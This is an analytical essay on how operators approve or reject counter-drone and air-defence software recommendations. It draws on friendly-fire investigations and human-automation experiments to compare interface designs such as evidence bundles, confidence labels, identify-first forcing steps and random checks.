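Early accounts of the drone attack that killed U.S. troops in Jordan conflicted. *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024) reported that the defenders might have confused the drone with an American one returning to base. A week later, *Drone that killed U.S. troops in Jordan probably went undetected* (Horton, Nakashima and Oakford) described an initial military assessment that the drone might have flown too low for anyone to notice. The Army's full investigation supports neither account in its original form.

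According to The Washington Post (2025), which obtained the report, the base was warned about 90 minutes before the attack that militias were discussing a strike. At 5:30 a.m. the watch team followed an American drone as it finished its flight. A minute later an unknown object appeared on the radar display, approaching from the south. The team was watching the friendly drone land and had the camera pointed at it. Nobody assessed the object as a threat or told people to take cover, and the attack drone hit the living quarters four minutes later.

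Crew members told investigators they hadn't seen the attack drone on their screens. They described two objects they had taken for birds or thought were too far away to matter. The radars could detect an object but not classify it as a drone.

This only partly fits the definition of an omission error. The display showed the object but gave no label or recommendation to single it out. If the crew ignored the object because they expected the system to tell them which objects mattered, they relied too much on the automation. If they looked at it and decided it was a bird, they made an ordinary error of judgment. If they were watching the other drone, their attention was elsewhere. The findings best support the last explanation, but investigators also pointed to exhaustion after long shifts and confusion over who was responsible for what. The night shift was led by an enlisted soldier, and its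 crew "did not feel fully empowered" to make important decisions.

Better classification software might have helped by raising the object's priority and giving the crew a recommendation to approve. But Tower 22 had only electronic systems for disabling drones or disrupting their flight, and a higher headquarters had refused its request for a system that could shoot them down. The crew's best option may have been to sound the alarm, which needed no weapon and could easily be done in four minutes.

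An Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait on 1 March 2026. Army investigators found that neither radar nor any other defence had detected it, according to ABC News' *Army investigation indicates air defenses failed in deadly Kuwait attack*. No alarm sounded, and survivors remembered an unusual noise for about ten seconds before the impact. The operators had no track on the screen and therefore no recommendation to approve, so the attack does not show how carefully operators check recommendations.

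### Two laser engagements in Texas

Two incidents in Texas in February 2026 involved counter-drone weapons, so they are in principle more relevant than accidents with large missiles. In the first, operators reportedly aimed a laser at a party balloon, and accounts conflict over whether they hit anything. In the second, a laser fired on a drone belonging to US Customs and Border Protection.

The public record does not show what the software recommended in either case, how it had labelled the tracks, how long the operators had, or what else they could see. Neither engagement can therefore be classified as a failure caused by operators deferring to the software, disbelieving it, or having bad information. For example, if the software called the balloon a drone and a camera showed a balloon, the operators deferred to a wrong label, but if the software identified nothing and a person picked out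 the target, there was no recommendation to approve.

The second incident suggests that investigators should find out whether anyone had sent the agency's flight schedule, whether the software had received it, and whether the schedule was on the screen when the operators fired. The schedule matters because radar and cameras may not distinguish a government drone from a smuggler's.

The downing of US F-15s over Kuwait in 2026, reportedly by a fighter pilot, doesn't test operators' approval of software recommendations at all.

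### Service culture or software development

Kahn and colleagues explain the Patriot and Vincennes accidents through differences between the Army and the Navy. On their account, the Army relied more on the system and the Navy relied more on people, yet each had at least one disaster. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis can both identify tracks automatically, present threats for an operator to engage, or fire on their own while an operator watches. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default. The Navy had several qualified sailors work on identifying each track, even when Aegis could do it alone, and its training stressed that equipment might fail.

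The comparison shows that a rule requiring human approval can mean very different things in two organisations. Kahn and colleagues found that in some of the Patriot incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified track, so requiring consent was not enough to stop operators from deferring to the system.

But the comparison has few cases, and Patriot and Aegis are less alike than it implies. Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all-or-none, with few points at which operators could influence an engagement. Aegis lets commanders automate identification and firing separately. Navy crews may have exercised more judgment partly because their system gave them more opportunities to do so. Also, the Navy training manual that Kahn and colleagues quote dates from 1991, three years after the Vincennes incident.

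The Gettysburg accident, a month after their report came out, weakens the contrast further. It happened in the service that supposedly favoured human judgment, and investigators blamed over-reliance on technology. The 1991 manual had a similar weakness. It warned that IFF equipment might malfunction, but told crews who were short of time and could not get a correct reply to assume that the contact was an enemy. If the IFF system was broken, a crew short of time would therefore treat friendly aircraft as hostile.

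Ding argues that explanations based on crews and their organisations miss an earlier cause, "waterfall" development, in which contractors complete each stage of a system before starting the next and operators try it only near the end, when major changes cost too much. Jaffe recalled that RCA sent the Navy a document of software requirements for Aegis and got one meeting of a few hours to discuss it. Government auditors found that crews in later sea trials could predict roughly where, when and how the mock attacks would come. Such trials could show little about how people would read the display in a real fight.

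Ding's strongest evidence comes from the history of Patriot. He reports that tests before the war had revealed the risk of mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody had corrected the problem or included it in training. Exercises had also revealed poor IFF performance. A Defense Science Board task force, which reviewed Patriot for the Pentagon in 2005, wrote that it "remains puzzled" about why this had never led to a robust fix. Ding thinks that more experienced operators would probably not have reduced the risk much, because they would still have had too little time and information to overrule the system.

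That last claim is too strong for the Tornado case. The British board thought the crew would probably have reached a different conclusion if they had waited or seen the wider air picture, which commanders could have supplied without rewriting any software. Ding also chose cases in which something went wrong with systems built in the usual way. Without comparable figures for systems that operators helped to design, we can't tell from these accidents how much the method of development matters.

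Ding contrasts this with an Air Force program for planning flights, which the service had developed with frequent feedback from users. During the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, its developers fixed an overload within 12 hours, which suggests they could respond quickly to users. However, the program scheduled flights for 17 days and did not identify targets, and Ding acknowledges that the evidence covers only one mission.

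The two explanations are more compatible than their different emphases suggest. Hawley, on whom Ding relies heavily, blames both rote training and late testing. The Navy found an IFF software problem on Gettysburg that affected ships across the fleet, which supports Ding, but the failure to tell the new shift about the problem was organisational. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and begun 15 training initiatives. Because it did both at once, a fall in mistaken engagements wouldn't show which had worked.

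### What the accidents have in common

Each of the five better-documented cases turned on what an object was or whose it was.

| Case | What the crew thought it was | What it was | Evidence that could have corrected them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Anti-radiation missile | Friendly jet | The wider air picture, which the battery lacked |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Ballistic missile | Radar interference | Disputed between the Army board and Hawley |
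| Vincennes, 1988 | Descending fighter | Climbing airliner | Altitude data in the ship's own system |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Anti-ship missile | Friendly jet | Several indications available aboard |
| Tower 22, 2024 | Bird or distant object, if noticed | Attack drone | The radar contact, the earlier warning and a camera pointed elsewhere |

Better pairing of weapons with targets would not have prevented any of these mistakes. A Patriot missile was a reasonable response to an incoming anti-radiation missile, but no such missile was coming. A console on which the operator only accepts or rejects a weapon would have directed attention to the choice of weapon, which was already sound.

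This pattern may be exaggerated because some errors are more likely to be investigated than others. The military investigates when a crew shoots down a friendly aircraft, and the public usually hears about it. But if software assigns a jammer to a drone that jamming can't affect, the drone gets through and the event may look like an ordinary miss. Bad pairings of weapon and target could therefore be common in drone defence and still almost never appear in a published investigation.

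Accidents are a poor guide to how often operator approval works, because they include only the cases where it failed. Suppose software makes 20 wrong recommendations to fire on friendly aircraft. If operators reject 16, there are four accidents, and if they reject none, there are 20. In both cases, an investigator who studies only the accidents finds that approval failed every time. To tell the two cases apart, the military would also have to record the recommendations that operators rejected and find out which rejections were right.

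An operator aboard the cruiser Gettysburg may have refused to approve a shot at a friendly jet. Investigators found that the ship had also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it, and published accounts do not explain why. If an operator recognised the jet, the approval step prevented a mistaken shot within minutes of failing to prevent two others. However, the crew may have held fire only because the warning had reached them.

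## Interface designs that support real judgment

In several of these accidents, the person who approved the shot did not receive, or misread, evidence that could have corrected the crew. Better screens could solve part of that problem. Doroftei and colleagues, at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, draw much of their advice on counter-drone interfaces from trials in COURAGEOUS, an EU-funded project to standardise how countries test counter-drone systems.

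### Lessons from the COURAGEOUS trials

An operator who has to open several windows to check a track will often skip the check. Doroftei and colleagues recommend that every high-priority alert come with an "evidence bundle", a panel showing the map, the latest camera or infrared frame, any radio identification and a short timeline of the track. They report that bundles reduced switching between tabs and led to fewer contradictory interpretations. The bundle does not include a list of friendly flights, although the paper suggests elsewhere that interfaces include flight authorisations where services provide them. At a military base, that list may be the most useful item, since the accidents involved mistakes about what an object was or whose it was. After 2003, instructors taught Patriot crews to question a track's label, and a good bundle would show the information needed to do that without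 the operator having to request it.

The paper also recommends that the camera turn automatically towards a track as soon as the operator selects it. Suppose steering the camera by hand takes four seconds, and comparing the image with the flight list takes five. In 35 seconds, an operator can complete three checks with manual steering, and up to seven if the camera turns instantly. A real camera needs time to turn, though, and can usually follow only one drone closely. At Tower 22, the camera was pointing at a friendly drone when the attack drone approached.

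Old data can also mislead an operator. A drone flying at 40 metres per second may be 120 metres from its symbol on the screen if the symbol has not updated for three seconds. Fading halos or colours can show how recently a track was updated, and a small timeline can show when the sensors lost the track and found it again. For closer checks, Doroftei and colleagues recommend a replay of the last 15 to 30 seconds, which can help an operator work out which track is which after a drone has passed behind something. At normal speed, even a 15-second replay would use almost half of the operator's 35 seconds, so it suits a single suspicious drone better than a swarm.

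Too many alerts at once cause a different failure, in which the operator reacts to whatever appeared last. The proposed remedy is to group alerts that arrive close together, limit repeats from the same track, and keep alerts unobtrusive if their severity or confidence is low. During a surge, the map also clusters low-priority tracks, which saves attention but could hide an attack drone that the software has ranked too low. A designer could reduce that risk by having the map show a track separately whenever it turns towards the base.

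Doroftei and colleagues write that quick camera cueing and evidence bundles had a "clear, measurable impact", but they publish no measurements, so readers cannot tell how many seconds each feature saves or how many errors it prevents. They also do not name the systems, in order to protect the trial participants' data. Their advice is still plausible, and it comes from people who have watched operators at work.

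Most of the proposed performance measures reward speed. Three measure how long the operator takes to acknowledge an alert, get a camera onto a track, and reach a verified decision that the track is harmless or a threat. An operator who wrongly verifies a friendly drone as hostile in four seconds would score better on the last of these than one who identifies it correctly in nine. The other measures include false alarms and the number of tracks the interface can handle before it slows down. None of the measures counts the wrong recommendations that operators approve. The organisers could get that figure by seeding errors into the same trials, and could then compare how often operators catch them with and without the evidence bundle.

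### Displaying uncertainty

The label "hostile" looks the same whether the software has strong evidence or almost none. Doroftei and colleagues therefore want the main display to include confidence badges or small bars showing each sensor's contribution. These help operators catch errors only if the software tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

Golovchits, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection*, tested a signal of this kind on colour and infrared video of small drones. Their detectors produced the usual detection score and a measure of how little evidence supported each detection. The researchers in effect calculated how often this measure rated a randomly chosen wrong detection as more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one. Over all detections, it did so at least 96% of the time, but 85% of those detections were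 errors, mostly easy ones with low scores. Among detections that scored high enough for the tracker to use, the figure was only 82%, compared with 87% for the usual score. The margins of error overlap, so the new measure may be no worse than the usual score, but it was no better.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 confident detections are wrong, and the console flags the most uncertain ones for checking. For a signal of that quality, a threshold that flags 15% of the correct detections would typically flag about 60% of the wrong ones. The operator would get 159 flags, including 12 of the 20 errors. Checking these is still much more efficient than checking all 1,000, but the operator may wrongly treat the other 841 as safe, when 8 of them are errors.

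The detector's errors also concerned only whether it had found a drone, not whose drone it was. A badge that shows "97%" should therefore specify what the percentage measures, because an operator could easily mistake confidence in the detection for confidence that the drone is hostile.

Even accurate confidence labels may not help. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, gave 131 students 200 missions each. In each mission, a program recommended one of two uncrewed vehicles, and the student had 25 seconds to accept its choice or pick the other. The program was right 75% of the time. About half of the students also saw a label marking each recommendation as "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The program was right in 90% of the missions labeled "highly" confident and 60% of those labeled "somewhat" confident.

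The confidence labels did not improve decisions overall. Students caught 74% of the wrong recommendations marked "somewhat confident" but only 64% of those marked "highly confident". Every 100 missions included 20 wrong recommendations with the lower label and 5 with the higher one, so students caught about 18 of 25, or 72%. Students who saw no labels caught 73%. The labels mostly changed which errors people caught. That could be harmful in drone defence, because software would assign high confidence to a friendly drone it mistook for an identical-looking attacker, and people may be less likely to catch such errors.

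Some evidence supports confidence displays. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by McGuirl and Sarter in which pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft showed less automation bias when they saw the aid's current confidence than when they knew only its overall reliability. However, many of those pilots rejected all low-confidence advice, including correct advice.

A console can also display the causes of uncertainty. If it shows a message that the transponder receiver has been failing since 14:10, the operator can see why a missing reply means little. A lower percentage would not explain that. The message takes a second or two to read and applies to every track that depends on the faulty sensor. The new shift aboard USS Gettysburg lacked that kind of information. Doroftei and colleagues also recommend displaying the health of the sensors and the current wind, visibility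 and radio congestion.

### Explanations and the runner-up weapon

A designer can also have the software explain its recommendation. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation by chatbots, cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task unaided. By that standard, "hostile because it is low, fast and heading for the base" is a poor explanation. The operator can confirm all three facts and still be wrong, because they also describe a friendly drone returning to base. A better explanation is "hostile because it has no orange bands", shown beside an enlarged image of the drone so that the operator can check it quickly.

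Explanations can also increase trust in wrong answers. *Who Does What*, a study of the roles people assign to language models, cites research in which explanations led users to overestimate how accurate the models' answers were.

For a weapon-target pairing, the most useful explanation may be the best alternative and why the software rejected it. In the earlier example with one jammer and one interceptor, the console could show that sending the interceptor to drone A gives an expected loss of 1.8, while jamming A gives 4.4 because the jammer is less likely to stop it. An operator who suspects that A is friendly would see that a less destructive option exists, and that the reason for rejecting it applies only if A is hostile. The console could also show the probability of A being friendly at which the recommendation would change, which is 14% in this example. The operator would then only have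 to judge whether the probability is above or below 14%.

Tatasciore and colleagues tested a display similar to the first part of this idea. In half the missions, charts compared the two vehicles on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect them. The charts also showed which conditions, such as rain, the program had taken into account.

| | Basic display | Side-by-side reasons |
|---|---|---|
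| Right recommendations accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Overall accuracy (calculated) | 82.5% | 86.5% |
| Average time for a correct decision | 11.7 s | 10.7 s |

The reasons made people faster and more accurate, mainly because people rejected good advice less often. The reasons barely affected how often people caught bad advice, even though the charts contained the evidence. If the program had overlooked rain on a vehicle's route, for example, the rain symbol was on the map but missing from the chart. A student had to compare the two to spot the mistake, because the chart alone seemed to justify choosing the wrong vehicle.

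Other experiments have had mixed results. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, includes studies in which showing more of the software's reasoning helped people accept correct proposals and reject wrong ones. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, participants could pay to check the advice with a calculator. Showing them more of the reasoning led them to check less and did not make their decisions more accurate. They checked more, and rejected more wrong advice, when the stakes were higher. This is mildly encouraging for weapon approval, though the stakes in the experiment were small payments.

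Showing operators the reasons without a recommendation may not solve the problem either. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues varied the two separately in a similar task. People seemed to examine the extra information more closely when they had no recommendation, but it improved their decisions only when they also had one.

Showing operators the runner-up weapon is therefore useful, mainly because it helps them accept good advice and find another weapon. It does little to protect against a wrong identification, because the software uses the same identification to score both weapons. The earlier experiment by Tatasciore and Loft showed that it also does not make up for a lack of time.

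### Asking for the operator's identification first

An operator who reads "hostile" before looking at the camera may look mainly for signs that the label is right. A forcing step makes the operator form or state a judgment before approving. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to fields such as medicine and aviation, where forcing steps include checklists and requiring doctors to consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

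Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the photographs. In the first design, participants answered before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. In the second, they had to click a button to see the suggestion, and in the third, they waited 30 seconds for it. Other participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, or worked without AI.

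| | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing step | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Found the right ingredient, all photographs | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Forcing steps reduced overreliance, but people shown a wrong AI suggestion still did much worse than people without AI. Total accuracy hardly changed. Judging by the figures, accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%. Participants with a forcing step therefore caught more bad advice but followed good advice less often, which is worthwhile only if following bad advice does more harm than ignoring good advice. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference among the three forcing designs, so their experiment does not show that answering first works better than waiting.

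*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports that the benefit of judging first mostly disappeared once people saw the AI's answer. In the experiment, 150 people read witness statements and rated the probability of a defendant's guilt as low, medium or high. A fictitious AI was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third. In the third case, 66% of those who judged first gave the right rating, compared with 37% of those who had already seen the AI's answer. After those who judged first saw the wrong answer and could revise their rating, only 43% were right. In the other group, 34% were right after confirming or changing the AI's answer, and the difference between the two groups' final ratings was not significant.

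Only 25 of the 150 people adopted the AI's wrong answer, while 67 settled on "medium". In the two cases where the AI was right, only 35% of those who judged first rated both correctly before seeing its answers, compared with 63% of those who saw the answers first.

Other studies found no benefit, or even harm. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing steps failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), people wrote their own answers before they saw the AI's. This did not reduce the harm from the AI's errors, and people relied on the AI more in tasks without the step, perhaps because they were tired of the extra effort. A crew that has to identify every drone in training but not in combat might likewise rely more on the software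 in combat.

Time pressure makes forcing steps more useful but harder to fit in. When people solved alien puzzles under time pressure, answering before seeing the AI's advice reduced overreliance but added 14 seconds per puzzle. In an exploratory analysis by Swaroop and colleagues, answering first was associated with an increase in accuracy on hard puzzles from 55% to 70% among hurried people who tended to over-rely on the AI. Those who did not over-rely were about as accurate either way, and on hard puzzles they were faster when they saw the advice first. People's tendency to over-rely stayed fairly stable during the session, so a unit might be able to identify the operators who need the step.

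On a counter-drone console, a track could first appear with a neutral symbol while the camera turns towards it. The operator would press a key for "friendly", "hostile" or "can't tell", and the console would then display the software's label and recommended weapon. If the two identifications agreed, one more press would approve the engagement. If they differed, the console would lock the gun until the operator had opened the list of friendly flights, but would still allow the jammer. The lock matters because Agudo's participants tended to abandon a correct first judgment when they only had to confirm or change the AI's answer.

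If each drone takes five seconds to check and half a second for the keypress, ten drones would take 55 seconds, but the operator has only 35. Some of this work could be done during the 20 seconds in which the software tracks and classifies the drones, because the operator does not yet need the software's label. Those 20 seconds would be enough to identify three drones, provided the camera can show enough detail at more than 3 km. The operator has ample time to check a single intruder, but in a swarm can check only selected tracks.

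### Approving clear tracks together

An interface can split the batch to give the operator more time for doubtful drones. Suppose ten drones are approaching, the operator has 35 seconds, and the software classes eight drones as clearly hostile and two as doubtful. Approving the eight together takes 5 seconds, which leaves 15 seconds for each doubtful one, enough for a five-second camera check and a short radio call.

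How well this works depends on how accurately the software sorts the drones. In an example where one of the ten drones is friendly, an operator might recognise it 95% of the time with a 15-second check and 80% of the time with a five-second check. If the software puts the friendly drone in the doubtful group 80% of the time, the operator catches it 76% of the time. An operator who instead gives five-second checks to six drones chosen at random catches it 48% of the time. Sorting is better as long as the software puts the friendly drone in the doubtful group at least about half of the time.

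The split fails completely when the software is confident in a wrong identification. Suppose a friendly unit starts flying a commercial model that the software has encountered only as an enemy drone. The software then puts the friendly drone among the clear tracks every time, and the operator approves the shot in the first five seconds. The procedure looks thorough because the operator carefully checks two other drones, but those checks can't catch the error.

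Janssens and Middeldorp (2026), in *Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing*, describe a hypothetical company that trains a radar detector only on fixed-wing drones and wins a contract because of the detector's high accuracy. Attackers then send a rotary-wing drone to a public event, and the system misses it. The security officer had no reason to doubt the accuracy figure because the company had not disclosed the gap in its data. Janssens and Middeldorp want developers to register their test designs in advance, and to register later updates, so that buyers can see what an accuracy figure covers. This would help a commander judge whether to trust a "clear" reading at a particular site.

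Random checks offer some protection during an engagement. The console picks one or two of the eight clear tracks at random, keeps them out of the batch and presents each one for a five-second check. One check reduces the time for each doubtful drone from 15 seconds to 12.5, and two reduce it to 10. The table shows the chance of catching at least one error among the clear tracks, assuming that the operator recognises a friendly drone in 80% of checks and that checks fail independently.

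| Friendly drones among the eight clear tracks | One random check | Two random checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% |
| 4 | 40% | 66% |
| 8 | 80% | 96% |

Random checks are therefore poor at finding a single mistake but good at revealing that the software has mislabelled a whole friendly formation. They help only if the operator completes them before approving the batch and stops the batch if a check reveals an error. The checks delay the eight approvals by five or ten seconds, which leaves less time for a second shot at any drone that survives the first.

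Random checks also show over time how reliable the "clear" category is. If an operator would reliably recognise a friendly drone, finding none in 60 random checks implies that friendly drones make up less than about 5% of clear tracks, by the same arithmetic as for seeded errors. A quiet base may take years to complete 60 checks, but staff can speed this up by reviewing recorded images of clear tracks after each attack, which takes no time from the engagement.

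A commander can reduce the harm from the software's confident errors by using more than its confidence to decide which tracks are clear. For example, a track might count as clear only if no friendly flight is due in that sector and the recommended effector is a jammer. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* recommends forcing steps for cases where the AI does not display high confidence. That saves effort, but used alone it would exempt confident errors from those steps. For guns and missiles, the commander could require an individual check regardless of the software's confidence.

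### When time runs out

The operator may still be looking at a doubtful track when the 35 seconds end, so the designer has to decide in advance whether the system then holds fire or shoots. Let $p$ be the probability that the drone is hostile, $L_h$ the loss if a hostile drone gets through, and $L_f$ the loss if the effector brings down a friendly one. If the effector is equally likely to stop either, firing is better when

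$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{L_f}{L_h}$$

In the earlier example, the loss is 10 if a hostile drone gets through, 20 if the interceptor destroys a friendly drone, and 5 if a friendly drone is jammed. With these losses, firing the interceptor by default is better if $p$ is above 67%, and jamming by default is better if $p$ is above 33%. If the friendly aircraft may have people aboard and the loss from destroying it is 100, $p$ must be above 91% for firing by default to be better. These thresholds don't account for other uses the defender could make of the same effector.

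The right value of $p$ is the probability that an unanswered track is hostile, which may differ greatly from the average for all tracks. Suppose 950 of 1,000 tracks are hostile, and operators answer 900 in time. They are slowest on the doubtful ones, so only 60 of the remaining 100 are hostile. A designer who used the average of 95% would let the interceptor fire by default, but the correct figure of 60% supports only the jammer. If operators were instead too overloaded to reach those tracks, 95% might be about right.

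The console can partly tell these cases apart by recording whether anyone has opened the evidence for a track. It could hold fire if the operator has opened the evidence but not decided, and apply the commander's default if nobody has opened it. Holding fire should also trigger another protective action, such as a take-cover alarm.

If the software fires by default, the operator must notice a rare error and intervene. Shayne Loft, a psychologist who studies this problem, comments in the University of Western Australia's *Psychology research powers high-stakes performance* that people find it difficult to recover from a failure when automation works 99.9% of the time. The display can also affect how often operators intervene. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (2026), remote operators of an automated vehicle intervened more often when a visual alert about the system's state was missing, although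 the researchers had expected them to miss more of the occasions that required action. Reassuring feedback can prevent needless interventions, but a message such as "engagement proceeding normally" might also discourage an operator from stopping a bad shot.

A visible countdown may increase overreliance on the software. The 60-second limit in Swaroop and colleagues' experiment was only suggested, and people could keep working after the timer reached zero. Everyone in the second experiment had 20 minutes in total, but those who saw timers followed much more bad advice than those who didn't. A designer could instead mark each drone's last safe engagement point on the map, so that the operator can see the deadline without a countdown. This design would need a trial to test whether it reduces overreliance.

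### Dividing identification from weapon choice

A crew can also split identification and weapon approval between two people. One person identifies each track using the camera, the radio and the list of friendly flights, without seeing the recommended weapon. The other sees the recommendation but can't approve it until the first has confirmed that the track is hostile. This keeps the choice of weapon from distracting the crew from the track's identity.

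Two operators handle fewer drones when one identifies them and the other chooses weapons than when each does both jobs. Suppose identification takes five seconds per drone and choosing a weapon takes two. In 35 seconds, one operator doing both jobs can handle five drones, so two can handle ten. If they divide the jobs, they can finish only six, because identification is the slower step. Adding a second person to identify drones would let the crew finish ten in 29 seconds.

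The two people also need different evidence, because the earlier experiment with two-person crews suggests that a second person who reads the same label adds little. The person identifying the drone should therefore record an answer before seeing the software's label. The crew also needs a clear rule for tracks on which that person has not yet answered. Doroftei and colleagues found that consistent colours and symbols made handovers between team members smoother.

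Divided roles suit a permanent base that has enough staff and faces a few drones at a time. A vehicle crew facing a swarm would probably do better to split the tracks among themselves, with each person checking the identity of the most doubtful tracks in their share.

### The designs compared

| Design | Failure it addresses | Evidence | Cost or saving in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence bundle with friendly flights | Relevant evidence is hard to reach | Lessons from trials, without effect sizes (Doroftei and colleagues) | Saves searching; about 5 s to read per track |
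| Camera turns on selection | Too little time to check | Lessons from trials, without effect sizes | Saves perhaps 4 s per check |
| Data-freshness marks | Operator trusts an old position | Lessons from trials, without effect sizes | Almost none |
| Grouped alerts | Overload | Lessons from trials, without effect sizes | Saves time, but may hide a misjudged track |
| Confidence labels | Operator treats all advice as equally reliable | No overall gain (Tatasciore and colleagues); weaker at separating confident errors (Golovchits and colleagues) | A second or less to read |
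| Runner-up and reason | Operator rejects good advice or overlooks another weapon | More right advice accepted, but no more wrong advice caught (Tatasciore and colleagues) | Saved 1 s per decision |
| Identification before recommendation | Software's label shapes what the operator sees | Less overreliance (Buçinca and colleagues), but the gain can fade (Agudo and colleagues) and some studies found none | About 5.5 s per drone; 14 s per puzzle in one experiment |
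| Split batch | Operator spreads attention too thinly | Calculation only; depends on good sorting | 5 s for the clear group |
| Random checks | Software is confidently wrong | Calculation only; best against widespread errors | 5 s per check |
| Default set for each effector | Operator doesn't answer in time | Calculation only | None |
| Separate identification and weapon roles | Weapon choice distracts from identity | Indirect, from accidents and crew experiments | Two people handle 6 drones instead of 10 |
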